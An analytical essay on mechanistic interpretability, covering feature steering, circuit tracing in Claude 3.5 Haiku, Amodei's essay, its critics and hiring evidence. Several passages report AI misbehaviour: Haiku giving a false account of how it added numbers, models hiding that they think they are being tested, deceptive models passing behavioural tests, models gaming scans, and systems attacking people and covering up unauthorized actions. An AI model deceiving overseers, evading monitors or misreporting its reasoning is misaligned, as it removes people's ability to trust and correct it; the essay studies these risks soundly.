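Anthropic's announcement called the demonstration "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. This accurately describes the edit, since the researchers changed only one direction in one layer. The effect on behaviour was much less precise. The model lost some of its ability to write recipes, putting seawater in one for pretzels, and Anthropic displayed a notice telling users not to expect "reasonable" responses. Anthropic was more careful in its *Interpretability info sheet* for policymakers, which says researchers might achieve precise control over behaviour "in future".

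Templeton and colleagues compared feature steering with another method only informally, in seven cases where feature steering worked. For each case, they built an alternative steering direction by taking the average activations on one or two examples with the concept and subtracting the average on one or two examples without it. The alternative worked about as well in two cases and failed in five. They did not claim that feature steering beats other methods. They warned that the alternative might match or beat it if given more examples, and left a proper comparison to others.

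Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) carried out such a comparison in *AxBench*. They used two small open models from Google, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and took 500 concepts for each of four layers. For each concept, they had a model answer ten ordinary instructions while they used each method to work the concept into the answers. They used five of the instructions to choose how strongly to apply the method and the other five to test the result. A separate AI model then scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether the concept appears, whether the answer follows the instruction, and whether it reads fluently. The paper's diagram of the procedure uses the Golden Gate Bridge as its example.

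The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency), or zero if any of them is zero. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5. The pretzel recipe would probably earn 2 for the concept, but its overall score would be 0 if a judge gave it 0 for following the instruction.

Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive, and did worse than even the simple subtraction method that had failed in five of Anthropic's seven cases. The amount of data probably explains much of that reversal, since Wu and colleagues prepared 144 training examples per concept. They mention an earlier study in which autoencoders did better than the alternatives at stopping a model from using regular expressions (a notation for searching text) in its code.

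Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report better results for autoencoders. They argue that Wu and colleagues relied on poor feature labels and used one steering strength for all features. They labelled features by matching them with the tags that users put on posts in Stack Exchange forums, kept up to 50 well-matched features per forum that also seemed likely to affect the model's output, and chose a strength for each. On the same benchmark, steering then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power. It was still not fully competitive with prompting, though Jørgensen and Hansen think that comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions. Their selection makes the task easier, because they tested concepts for which they had found a good feature. Someone who wants to change a particular behaviour may find that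 the autoencoder has no good feature for it.

There is also direct evidence of damage to other abilities. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports a small experiment on another Google model, raising three features that had seemed connected with reasoning. The model originally scored 26.7% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 37.9% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four answer options each. Raising one feature left the AIME score unchanged but lowered the GPQA score to 33.3%. Raising either of the other two lowered both scores, in the worst cases to 10.0% on AIME and 13.6% on GPQA. The latter is worse than guessing, which suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. None of the features improved either score, though three features in one layer are too few to establish a general rule.

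Researchers are still trying to make steering more precise. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) is about predicting unwanted effects before anyone makes the edit. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that combining features with similar directions steers better than choosing features by the usual statistical methods. That result fits Templeton and colleagues' 2024 suspicion that they needed such extreme values because they were changing one feature without changing related ones.

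## The 2025 circuit-tracing results and Dario Amodei's essay

Golden Gate Claude showed that raising one feature could change a model's answers, but it revealed little about how features work together without intervention. On 27 March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on that question. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) set out a method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. Four weeks later Amodei used the results to argue that researchers had a real chance of understanding AI models before they became overwhelmingly powerful.

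### A replacement model that people can read

A sparse autoencoder gives researchers a list of the features active at one point in a model, but not how those features produce later ones. To study that, Ameisen and colleagues trained a related network called a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates what the model's neurons do. Transformer language models alternate between attention, which moves information from one word to another, and blocks of neurons, which process the information at each word. The transcoder replaces the neurons and leaves attention unchanged.

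1. Train the transcoder. At each layer ℓ it reads the residual stream, xℓ, and computes feature strengths aℓ = JumpReLU(Wℓ xℓ). JumpReLU keeps any value above a threshold and turns the rest into zero. A feature can contribute to the neurons' output at its own layer and at every later one, so the imitation of layer ℓ's output is a weighted sum of the features from layers 1 to ℓ. As with an autoencoder, the loss combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty.
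2. Put the transcoder in place of the neurons. The result is the replacement model. For Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder with 30 million features in total.
3. Correct the replacement model for one prompt. The researchers add back whatever the transcoder got wrong on that prompt and copy the original model's attention patterns. The output then matches the original exactly.
4. Draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features drive which. The strength of an arrow is the activation of the feature it starts from, multiplied by the weight of the connection.
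5. Prune the graph. This typically removes nine tenths of the features and other nodes, at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained.
6. Intervene in the original model. If the graph is right, suppressing a feature should weaken the features that depend on it and change the answer accordingly.

This example uses invented numbers to show how to read a graph. Suppose a feature for Texas needs a total input above 1 to switch on. A Dallas feature with an activation of 2 and a connection weight of 0.6 contributes 1.2, a feature for the word "state" contributes 0.5, and the correction from step 3 subtracts 0.2. The total is 1.5, so the Texas feature switches on. If a researcher halves the Dallas feature's activation, its contribution falls to 0.6 and the total to 0.9, so the Texas feature switches off.

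Templeton and colleagues suspected in 2024 that large models spread some features over several layers. Letting each feature write to many layers deals with this problem, but the replacement still differs from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested the uncorrected replacement for a small 18-layer model on words that the original had predicted correctly but without much confidence, and its top prediction matched the original's in only 50% of cases. The correction in step 3 makes the outputs match for a single prompt, but two models can reach the same answer by different steps, so the graph is a hypothesis until someone tests it on the original.

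The method also explains attention only partly. Because the researchers copy the attention patterns, a graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method with a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Haiku correctly completed with "Austin". The model might have identified Texas as the state and then Austin as its capital, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in training.

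In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that pushes the model to name a capital city. Together, this group and the Texas features push it towards "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that skips the Texas step, so the model seems to have both worked out the answer in steps and recalled it directly. The researchers then suppressed or replaced groups of features in Haiku itself.

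| Change made inside Haiku | What happened |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weakened, the "name a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku gave other state capitals |
| Suppress the "capital" features | The "name a capital" features weakened and the Texas features hardly changed |
| Suppress the "name a capital" features | Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital |
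| Replace the Texas features with California features | Haiku answered "Sacramento" |

The researchers took the California features from the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. Swapping in these features provides the best evidence for two-step reasoning, because a model that had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin would not have used the state to reach its answer. When the researchers substituted features for places that are not American states, they sometimes needed a stronger intervention to change the answer.

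Templeton and colleagues had found the features involved in a very similar calculation a year earlier, when they switched off features one at a time in a sentence about Kobe Bryant. The new papers added the connections between features and handled a weakness in this kind of test more carefully. For technical reasons, some effects of an intervention inside the model automatically agree with the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues gave most weight to changes in the final answer, which do not have to agree with it. They also labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, which made it harder to fit the labels to the results.

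### Rhymes, opposites and an invented explanation

In the best-known of the other examples, the researchers gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise the line and look for a rhyme at the end, because a language model produces one word at a time.

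These features influenced the whole line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku changed the words in the middle so that they led up to "habit". When they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 other poems, the new line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time. The same kind of edit had no effect at any other position in the carrot poem. But the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the transcoder had no features for the planned words in the other half or because Haiku doesn't always plan.

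In another experiment, the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used many of the same features for all three, then put the answer into the right language at the end. When the researchers replaced its features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, it gave a synonym in each language. This required about six times the natural activation, so the caveat about Golden Gate Claude's extreme settings applies here too. The languages also overlapped less than a short summary suggests. Of 27 shared features, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in all three pruned graphs.

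The arithmetic example bears most directly on safety. To add 36 and 59, Haiku used two paths at once. One estimated the answer at about 92. The other used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Haiku described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They also traced how it reached 95 in that conversation and found the same two paths, with no sign of the school method.

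Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but developed its own way of adding through training on the answers. The invented account is therefore not evidence that the model intended to mislead. But it means that a model's explanation of its own behaviour can be fluent, plausible and wrong, which is a problem for anyone who relies on such explanations to check a model.

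The feature for 6 plus 9 was unexpectedly active in a table of astronomical measurements and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku had to predict the year. Volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The citation doesn't look like an addition problem, so this is a good example of what the method can reveal.

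The researchers selected all of these examples from their successes. They estimated, with some hesitation, that the method gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they were judging a method they had developed themselves. They added that even the successful cases captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They presented the examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, and could not guarantee that the mechanisms operate more widely.

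### How the results reached a wider audience

Anthropic released no equivalent of Golden Gate Claude with these results. Readers could explore the graphs on an interactive page, but Lindsey and colleagues admitted that the page takes time to learn, and a pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. The examples were much easier to retell than the Arabic feature of 2023, since anyone can follow the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Willison, whose readers are mostly programmers, linked to both papers and highlighted the multilingual result as a hint of "an intriguing level of generalization".

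Amodei's essay then gave the work more publicity by retelling the Dallas, rhyming and language examples for people who don't read technical papers. He acknowledged that Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, and by hand, but left out the estimate that the method worked on a quarter of prompts. He also wrote that the company had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. That figure is closer to the number of candidate features in the largest autoencoder than to its roughly 12 million working features.

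### The argument of *The Urgency of Interpretability*

Amodei argued that many of the risks of AI come from not knowing how it works. Developers couldn't rule out that a model had learned to deceive people or seek power, because they couldn't predict such behaviour from its parameters. Questioning the model helped little because a deceptive model could lie, just as a terrorist could if asked whether they were one. This ignorance also made the danger hard to prove. Nobody had caught a model "red-handed" in a realistic setting, he wrote, so the debate rested on theoretical arguments that some people found compelling and others laughable.

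Amodei extends the point to misuse. Developers can find ways of tricking a model into giving dangerous information only one at a time, but seeing inside the model might let them block all such tricks systematically. He says opacity also keeps AI out of work where mistakes have serious consequences, and rules it out entirely for some decisions, such as mortgage assessments that the law requires lenders to explain. He mentions that understanding models might one day help settle whether they have experiences that matter morally, since what models say about themselves could be a product of training.

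Amodei then argues that the problem has become solvable. He cites the features of 2024, the circuits of 2025 and an exercise in which Anthropic deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw and asked several teams to find it. More than one team succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. From this he projects a "brain scan" that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems in an advanced model, including tendencies to lie, weak safeguards and gaps in ability. He would "bet strongly" on reaching that point within 5 to 10 years. He had already compared the research to an MRI in his interview with TIME the year before.

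In a footnote, Amodei explains that he wants the interpretability scan to serve as a test, like the separate data that machine learning researchers use to check a trained model. Researchers use separate data because a model can do well on examples it has seen without having learned the general rule. Similarly, if developers trained a model to produce reassuring scans, it might learn to look safe without becoming safe, and the scan would lose its value. He recommends that developers be very hesitant to train directly on the results and avoid using them too many times to adjust the training of any one model.

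Amodei thought the work was urgent because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it "basically unacceptable" for people to know nothing about how such systems work. He described a race between interpretability and model capabilities that could be partly won, because every improvement in the tools lets researchers find some problems they would otherwise have missed.

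If powerful AI arrives by the end of 2027 and the scan takes five years from Amodei's essay, the scan will come more than two years later, in April 2030. If it takes ten years, it will come in 2035. Amodei suggests that democracies could use export controls on chips to build a lead of one or two years over China, then spend part of it making interpretability more reliable before going further. That would not be long enough on the more pessimistic dates, so the plan works only if the scan arrives early, powerful AI arrives late, or a partial scan is good enough. Amodei also doubts that even companies within democratic countries would slow down, given the money at stake. He thinks compelling evidence of danger would make a slowdown barely possible, and that interpretability is the most likely source of such evidence.

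### Requests, job openings and a commercial motive

| Addressed to | What Amodei asks | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Work on interpretability directly | It gets less attention than new models but is arguably more important |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Give their existing efforts more resources | Success is likelier if the whole scientific community takes part |
| Academics and independent researchers | Join in larger numbers | Much of the work is basic science that needs little computing power |
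| Neuroscientists | Consider changing field | Artificial networks are much easier to record from than brains |
| Governments | Require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability | Companies could learn from one another, and the public could see which behave responsibly |
| Governments | Keep export controls on chips to China | A lead would give the research more time |

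Amodei says he does not want governments to mandate interpretability tests on AI models yet, because the technique is too immature for anyone to say what a law should require. In a footnote to his appeal to academics, he complains about reports that a major conference had rejected a popular workshop on interpretability.

Amodei also uses the essay to recruit. He invites scientists from other fields to consider interpretability and tells them that Anthropic's team is hiring research scientists and research engineers. He says the company is "doubling down" on the subject and investing in interpretability startups. He adds that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a unique commercial advantage in industries that value explanations, and that competitors who don't want this to happen should invest in it too.

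Amodei states these mixed motives openly, and they don't make his argument wrong, but they do make it harder to tell whether publicity had an effect. If Anthropic's interpretability team grew after April 2025, the essay may have attracted some of the recruits, but the company had already decided to expand before he published it. Applications from people who cite the essay, or growth at companies that hadn't already planned to expand, would be much better evidence.

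### How readers received the essay

Gülen's headline described the 2027 target as a plan to "decode AI". Amodei had promised only the ability to detect most of a model's problems, which researchers could do without fully explaining them.

Readers concerned with AI safety were divided. Some were glad that the head of a leading company had said plainly that nobody should deploy very powerful systems without understanding how they work. Others objected to his opening claim that nothing can stop the technology's progress, because that claim suits a company that makes money from it. Readers also disputed his statement that there was no solid real-world evidence of deception, since users had recently reported models that cheated on tasks and then misdescribed what they had done. In a footnote, Amodei partly anticipated this objection by distinguishing such cheating from a general intention to deceive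 in order to gain power.

Critics also questioned the exercise with the hidden flaw, where interpretability tools had no obvious advantage over other methods of investigation. The objection is fair. Some successful teams used the tools productively, which is evidence that the tools can help, but it doesn't show that they are needed unless teams without them did worse.

### Whether models are too complex to explain

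Three weeks after Amodei's essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) rejected its central hope in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher who takes the risks of AI seriously. He and Hiscott argued that years of effort had failed to give insight into how AI behaves, and they blamed a flawed assumption underlying the field.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers assume that they will end up with an explanation simple enough for a person to understand. Anthropic's own results give reasons to doubt this. Lindsey and colleagues needed a second model with 30 million features to study a lightweight one. Each of their graphs described a single prompt, and even after pruning they had to simplify it by hand. The graphs gave insight into only a quarter of cases. Larger models are even more complicated. The true explanation of why a model behaved as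 it did may be nearly as large as the model, in which case any version that people can follow will leave out things that matter.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also wrote in their newsletter that Google DeepMind, one of the main research groups, had announced in March 2025 that it was giving mechanistic interpretability a lower priority. In the version published by AI Frontiers, they wrote more exactly that the researchers were moving away from sparse autoencoders, their leading approach. This is less damaging, since a group can abandon one tool and keep the goal. But autoencoders were also the method behind the 2023 paper and Golden Gate Claude, so the announcement cast doubt on the results that had made the field famous.

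The best reply is that a partial explanation can be useful. Finding out whether Haiku really carried the 1 requires understanding only one small part of the model, and Lindsey and colleagues answered that question with an experiment that could have had the opposite result. Amodei makes a similar point when he says the race is not all or nothing. The reply does less to support the hope of a general brain scan, because a scan has to find problems nobody has thought to look for.

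Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the interpretability company Goodfire, published a more radical reply in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the field has been making its task harder than necessary and that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, including the neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In the image model where they found that neuron, the last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Ordinary improvements to the model's design raised the share to between 99% and 100%, with the same size and training data.

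Cammarata says people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If he is right, researchers can study a model's own neurons and don't need a replacement model. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and it conflicts with much earlier work. Bricken and colleagues, for example, found that a human rater could make no sense of the median neuron in their language model. But their model had only one layer, and part of Cammarata's argument is that the early test cases were unrepresentative.

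### Whether interpretability can find a deceptive model

Neel Nanda, who had independently checked Anthropic's 2023 results and now ran Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published a more limited objection in early May. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), he supports investment in the field but doubts that current approaches, whether or not they look inside the model, will ever be reliable enough to guarantee that a superintelligent system is safe.

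Nanda's reasons are that interpretability methods make errors, that researchers have no independent record of a model's thoughts to check them against, and that it is much harder to show that deception is absent than to find an instance of it. The largest autoencoder, for example, had no features for some London boroughs that the model knew about, and a search for deceptive plans could miss them in the same way. Judging a model by its behaviour instead also has a weakness, since a sufficiently intelligent system could recognise the test and behave well until it was over.

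Nanda concludes that people should stop treating interpretability as the one right way to detect deception. He thinks they often do so because they hold behavioural tests to an unfairly strict standard. He recommends a portfolio of imperfect checks. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of deceptive models and internal checks miss 30%. Together they miss only 6% if they fail independently, but still 20% if every model that escapes the behavioural tests also escapes the internal checks. An internal check therefore adds most when it fails for different reasons than the behavioural tests do, which is also why Amodei is wary of training models on its results.

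Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the title of Nanda's post suggests. Amodei also expects developers to use scans alongside other methods, and he promises only a high probability of finding problems. They disagree about how far current methods can go. Amodei hopes for a tool reliable enough to guide decisions about the most powerful models, while Nanda thinks any decision that needs high reliability will have to be made without it.

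Some replies went further than Nanda. A commenter on his post pointed out that after finding a deceptive model, a developer may also have to convince others that it is deceptive, or find a way to use it safely anyway, and it is not obvious that interpretability helps with either. Another feared that even near-perfect detection would encourage people to hand over too much of the oversight. A more hopeful reader on LessWrong suggested using the tools to check whether a model's written reasoning matches its real reasoning, which is close to what Lindsey and colleagues had done with the sum 36 + 59.

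Nanda's doubts grew, and Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported his view that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". On 1 December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved over the past year from ambitious reverse engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. They wanted to measure progress by experiment as they went. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda used an example from Anthropic, where researchers studying whether a Claude model detected that it was being tested had got further with simple steering than with more complex methods.

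These statements came from researchers, whereas Amodei had written as the head of a company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work when OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire in 2026, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. This interest is some evidence that the field had gained standing with OpenAI's leadership. But Altman showed it in private business talks rather than in a public appeal like Amodei's, and so long after the essay that the two may be unrelated.

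### The goal for 2027 and the change of priorities in 2026

Amodei set Anthropic the goal that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. On 3 December 2026 Lindsey, who had led the work on Haiku, announced that the company's interpretability team had substantially changed its priorities over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact, as the circuit papers had tried to do. It now gives more weight to research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

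Lindsey's team wants to monitor activations directly, partly because developers are losing a simpler method of oversight. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other AI systems can read it for signs of trouble. But as models improve, they do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

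Another reason is that investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" to find out why it misbehaved. Lindsey writes that Claude and other systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Twenty months earlier, Amodei had written that nobody had solid evidence of deception in realistic settings, and he expected interpretability to supply it. Instead, the misbehaviour came to light while the systems were in use, and the interpretability team is now helping to explain it. These cases don't establish the general drive for power that Amodei had in mind, but they have made the practical need for the research much less speculative.

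The new priorities fit the wording of the 2027 goal better than the old ones, because detecting a problem does not require a complete account of the model. A monitor that reliably recognises an unspoken plan to cheat would be useful even if nobody could identify the circuit behind it. The change is harder to reconcile with the reasoning in Amodei's essay, which gave the circuit results as one of his main reasons for thinking the field was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". The teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have now both moved away from full reverse engineering as their main aim.

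Researchers are moving towards newer methods that describe a model's activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to write these descriptions and another copy to rebuild the activations from them. If the second copy succeeds, the description must contain much of the information in the activations. Researchers can read the descriptions directly, without labelling millions of features or tracing the arrows between them.

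Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It helped to diagnose behaviour relevant to safety and revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. In a separate trial, AI agents equipped with the method did better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. The exercise in Amodei's essay lacked this comparison. But training rewards the descriptions only for helping to rebuild the activations and does not directly require them to be true, so the researchers had to confirm their findings by other means.

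These results are progress towards the 2027 goal, though they don't settle whether Anthropic will reach it. Showing that a method detects most of a model's problems requires knowing how many problems the model has. Researchers know that number when they plant the flaws themselves, but planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise on their own. For a model in ordinary use, they can count only the problems already found.

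## Evidence from headcounts and hiring

In April 2024, a month before Golden Gate Claude, members of Anthropic's interpretability team estimated that there were "perhaps 50 full time positions" in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. Their team had 17 people, about a third of the total, and had hired 10 during 2023. Those 10 hires equal a fifth of the estimated positions, so one company's hiring decisions could noticeably change the size of the field.

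The team also expected to keep growing substantially through 2024 and into 2025, so the company had planned much of its later hiring before the demonstration.

### The team and the company in 2023

The Information reported that Anthropic's total staff grew from 85 at the start of 2023 to 300 later that year, or about 3.5 times as many. The interpretability team did not give its own size at the start of 2023, but it hired 10 people that year and had 17 members in early 2024. If nobody left, the team began 2023 with at most seven people, and with fewer if some of the 17 joined in 2024.

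| People who joined from January to April 2024 | Team at the start of 2023 | Team at the end of 2023 | Growth during 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 17 | 2.4 times |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 3 times |
| 3 | 4 | 14 | 3.5 times |
| 4 | 3 | 13 | 4.3 times |

The team grew faster than the company in 2023 only if it began the year with three people or fewer. In that case, at least four of the 17 joined in the first months of 2024. Departures make faster growth less likely. If two people left during 2023 and three joined in early 2024, the team grew from six people to 14, which is 2.3 times its starting size. The published figures are at least as consistent with the team growing more slowly than the company as with it growing faster.

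Other AI companies were also hiring quickly. According to The Information, OpenAI grew from 375 employees in February to 770, and Cohere, which develops language models, grew from 150 to 275. Synthesia, which makes video-generation software, grew from 139 to 300. The reporter, Akash Pasricha, did not find the hiring surprising, given how much money these companies had raised.

The dates also suggest that publicity explains few of these hires. The first episode came on 5 October 2023, and if Anthropic spread its ten hires evenly over the year, only two or three joined after that. Even those people had probably applied earlier. In its advertisement for a *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, first posted in early July, Anthropic wrote that it planned to hire a few people within two or three months and then probably slow down while the team settled. The advertisement gives no year, but it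 probably dates from 2023, because it links to an update from that May and not to the October paper.

### Counts from 2025

The most detailed later count is by Stephen McAleese, who listed about 70 organisations doing technical AI safety research and estimated the full-time staff of each. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) he put the total at about 600, twice his estimate for 2022. He gave each organisation one label, and the ten labelled interpretability have 122 people between them, including 40 at Anthropic and 29 at Goodfire.

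The counts of 50 and 122, made about a year and a half apart, measure different things, so they are weak evidence that mechanistic interpretability grew much faster than technical safety research as a whole. Anthropic's team counted positions focused on mechanistic interpretability, while McAleese gave each organisation one label and counted all its safety researchers under it. His total leaves out the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which he labelled differently, and may include Anthropic staff who do other safety research. Four of his ten organisations already existed in April 2024. Using his 2025 figures for three of them and 17 for Anthropic gives 42 people, which would leave only eight of the 50 positions for everyone else. Unless those groups were much smaller at the time, Anthropic's team probably used a narrower definition.

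McAleese's numbers are also rough. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what he called "an intuitive guess". When a reader was surprised by how few people he had listed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, he agreed that he might be underestimating their numbers. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 he had listed.

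McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year for technical safety researchers can't serve as a comparison either. He assumed that every organisation had always been its present size, so his model has 40 people at Anthropic in every year since 2021. In reality its interpretability team had 17 in April 2024. The rate depends on when organisations opened and closed and how big they are now, but not on how quickly they hired.

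Even so, the figure of 40 allows a rough comparison with Anthropic's overall growth. Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private technology firms, cites Amodei's remark in November 2024 that the staff had grown from about 300 to 950 in less than a year. At that pace, a team of 17 would have reached 54, and a team of 13 would have reached 41. If McAleese's guess is about right, interpretability did not grow faster than the rest of the company in the period that included Golden Gate Claude.

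Contrary Research also reports a total of 1,097 employees in 2025, up 471% since 2022. That would mean about 190 employees in 2022, more than twice as many as The Information reported for the start of 2023. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the 2025 total is a poor basis for further calculation.

Looser estimates are consistent with growth in the field but can't measure it. In a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin said the field had grown from a handful of people five years earlier to "potentially hundreds". Those people may include students and part-time researchers. Even the boundaries of a single company's team are unclear. Nanda said he would count as interpretability some of the work of Anthropic's alignment science team, which is separate from its official interpretability team. Anthropic's current interpretability page doesn't give the team's size.

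### New organisations

McAleese's list is more useful for its founding dates, which don't depend on his guesses about staff. Grouping his entries by year shows whether interpretability organisations made up a growing share of new safety organisations.

| Year founded | Technical safety organisations | Labelled as interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14 | 2 |
| 2023 | 10 | 1 |
| 2024 | 15 | 6 |
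| 2025 (part of the year) | 5 | 0 |

Three of the 24 organisations founded in 2022 and 2023 worked mainly on interpretability, compared with six of the 15 founded in 2024: Goodfire, Transluce, Guide Labs, Simplex, Tilde and Decode Research. Those six account for 57 of the 122 people in the interpretability category.

This is the best evidence in the headcounts that something happened to interpretability in particular. The change came after the October 2023 paper, departed from the earlier pattern and did not appear to the same degree elsewhere in AI safety. But the excess is only four organisations, and a few different labelling choices would remove much of it. McAleese also gives only the year each organisation opened, so some of the six may have opened before Golden Gate Claude.

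The research could also explain the timing at least as well as the publicity could, since people who start an interpretability laboratory are likely to read the papers themselves. Nothing similar followed Amodei's essay in 2025, though the list covers only part of that year and a new organisation can take months to set up.

### How Anthropic recruited with its results

Anthropic's job advertisements show when it began using the episodes in recruiting. In its July 2023 advertisement, the company introduced the team through older work, such as *Toy Models of Superposition*, and asked for scientists who had already done some interpretability research.

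By April 2024 Anthropic was also looking for engineers who merely wanted to learn about the subject. In its job listing *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, the company told them that *Towards Monosemanticity* had turned superposition from an open research question into "primarily an engineering challenge", so it was interested in hiring engineers "now more than ever".

This is unusually direct evidence of a motive. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had expected to slow its hiring of scientists. Now it wanted more engineers and gave the October paper as the reason. But the company knew its own results before any journalist or blogger wrote about them, so the effect came from the research rather than the publicity. The claim about engineering could also attract engineers, so Anthropic had little reason to express doubts about it in a job advertisement.

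After May 2024, Anthropic mentioned the publicity in its job advertisements. In a later version of the engineering vacancy, it described Golden Gate Claude as an initial demonstration of how features can change a model's behaviour, and directed applicants to the team's appearance on Hard Fork.

| Vacancy | When it was online | Research mentioned | Publicity mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Scientist | From July 2023 | *Toy Models of Superposition* and earlier work | None |
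| Research Engineer | By April 2024 | *Towards Monosemanticity* | None |
| Research Engineer, later version | After May 2024 | The features found in Claude 3 Sonnet | Golden Gate Claude and Hard Fork |
| Team Manager | By October 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity* and *Towards Monosemanticity* | Hard Fork |
| Research Scientist, later version | January 2026 | *Scaling Monosemanticity* and the circuit papers | Hard Fork |

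Anthropic's job advertisements still linked to the podcast some 20 months after the episode. The link was in an advertisement for managers by October 2024, in another interpretability vacancy by June 2025, and in the advertisement for research scientists that was online in January 2026. Anthropic may have found the podcast a good introduction for applicants, or it may have had no reason to rewrite the paragraph.

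Golden Gate Claude was a sensible choice for recruiting because it was popular with programmers, the kind of people Anthropic wanted to hire. The later engineering vacancy called for at least five to ten years of building software, and engineers with years of experience in large software systems may never have read an interpretability paper. Amodei's essay, which mentioned open positions on the team, could also have brought in applicants.

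However, a link in an advertisement doesn't show how many readers followed it, or whether they would have applied anyway. Anyone reading an interpretability vacancy has already found the field. The advertisements also don't show how many posts existed. In January 2026, for example, Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* stated that the team had no openings for managers, although it was "actively growing" its numbers of engineers and scientists.

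### Why newcomers became interested

Strad, a new graduate working in technology, posted a summary of Amodei's essay to the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025 and called the essay "very persuasive and informative". But Strad said that a video of Anthropic's interpretability team discussing its work had revived Strad's interest in the subject and prompted a deeper look at the research. Strad also recommended more outreach to bring people into the field.

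This is evidence that publicity can affect someone's interest. But Strad was returning to an earlier interest, and was writing articles about interpretability rather than taking a job in it. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire also helped make the essay convincing, so several influences worked together even in this case.

*On Learning Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how another learner entered the field, starting with Chris Olah's interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast and moving on to a technical paper and a set of coding exercises. The interview is not one of the publicity episodes examined here, but like good publicity, it gave a newcomer a simple picture of the field by comparing it to reading a program's source code.

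Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had found it depressing to hear that neural networks were impossible to understand, until he came across Olah's research on image models. He entered the field four or five years before the 2025 interview, so the later publicity could not have drawn him in.

The examples of two self-taught learners and one leading researcher show that people find the field by different routes, but not how common each route is. People who write about their interest online may also be more likely than others to have found the field through podcasts and essays. A survey of applicants would be more informative, particularly if they had to say how they first heard of interpretability before any of the episodes were named. Otherwise many would probably remember the bridge, whether or not it had influenced them.

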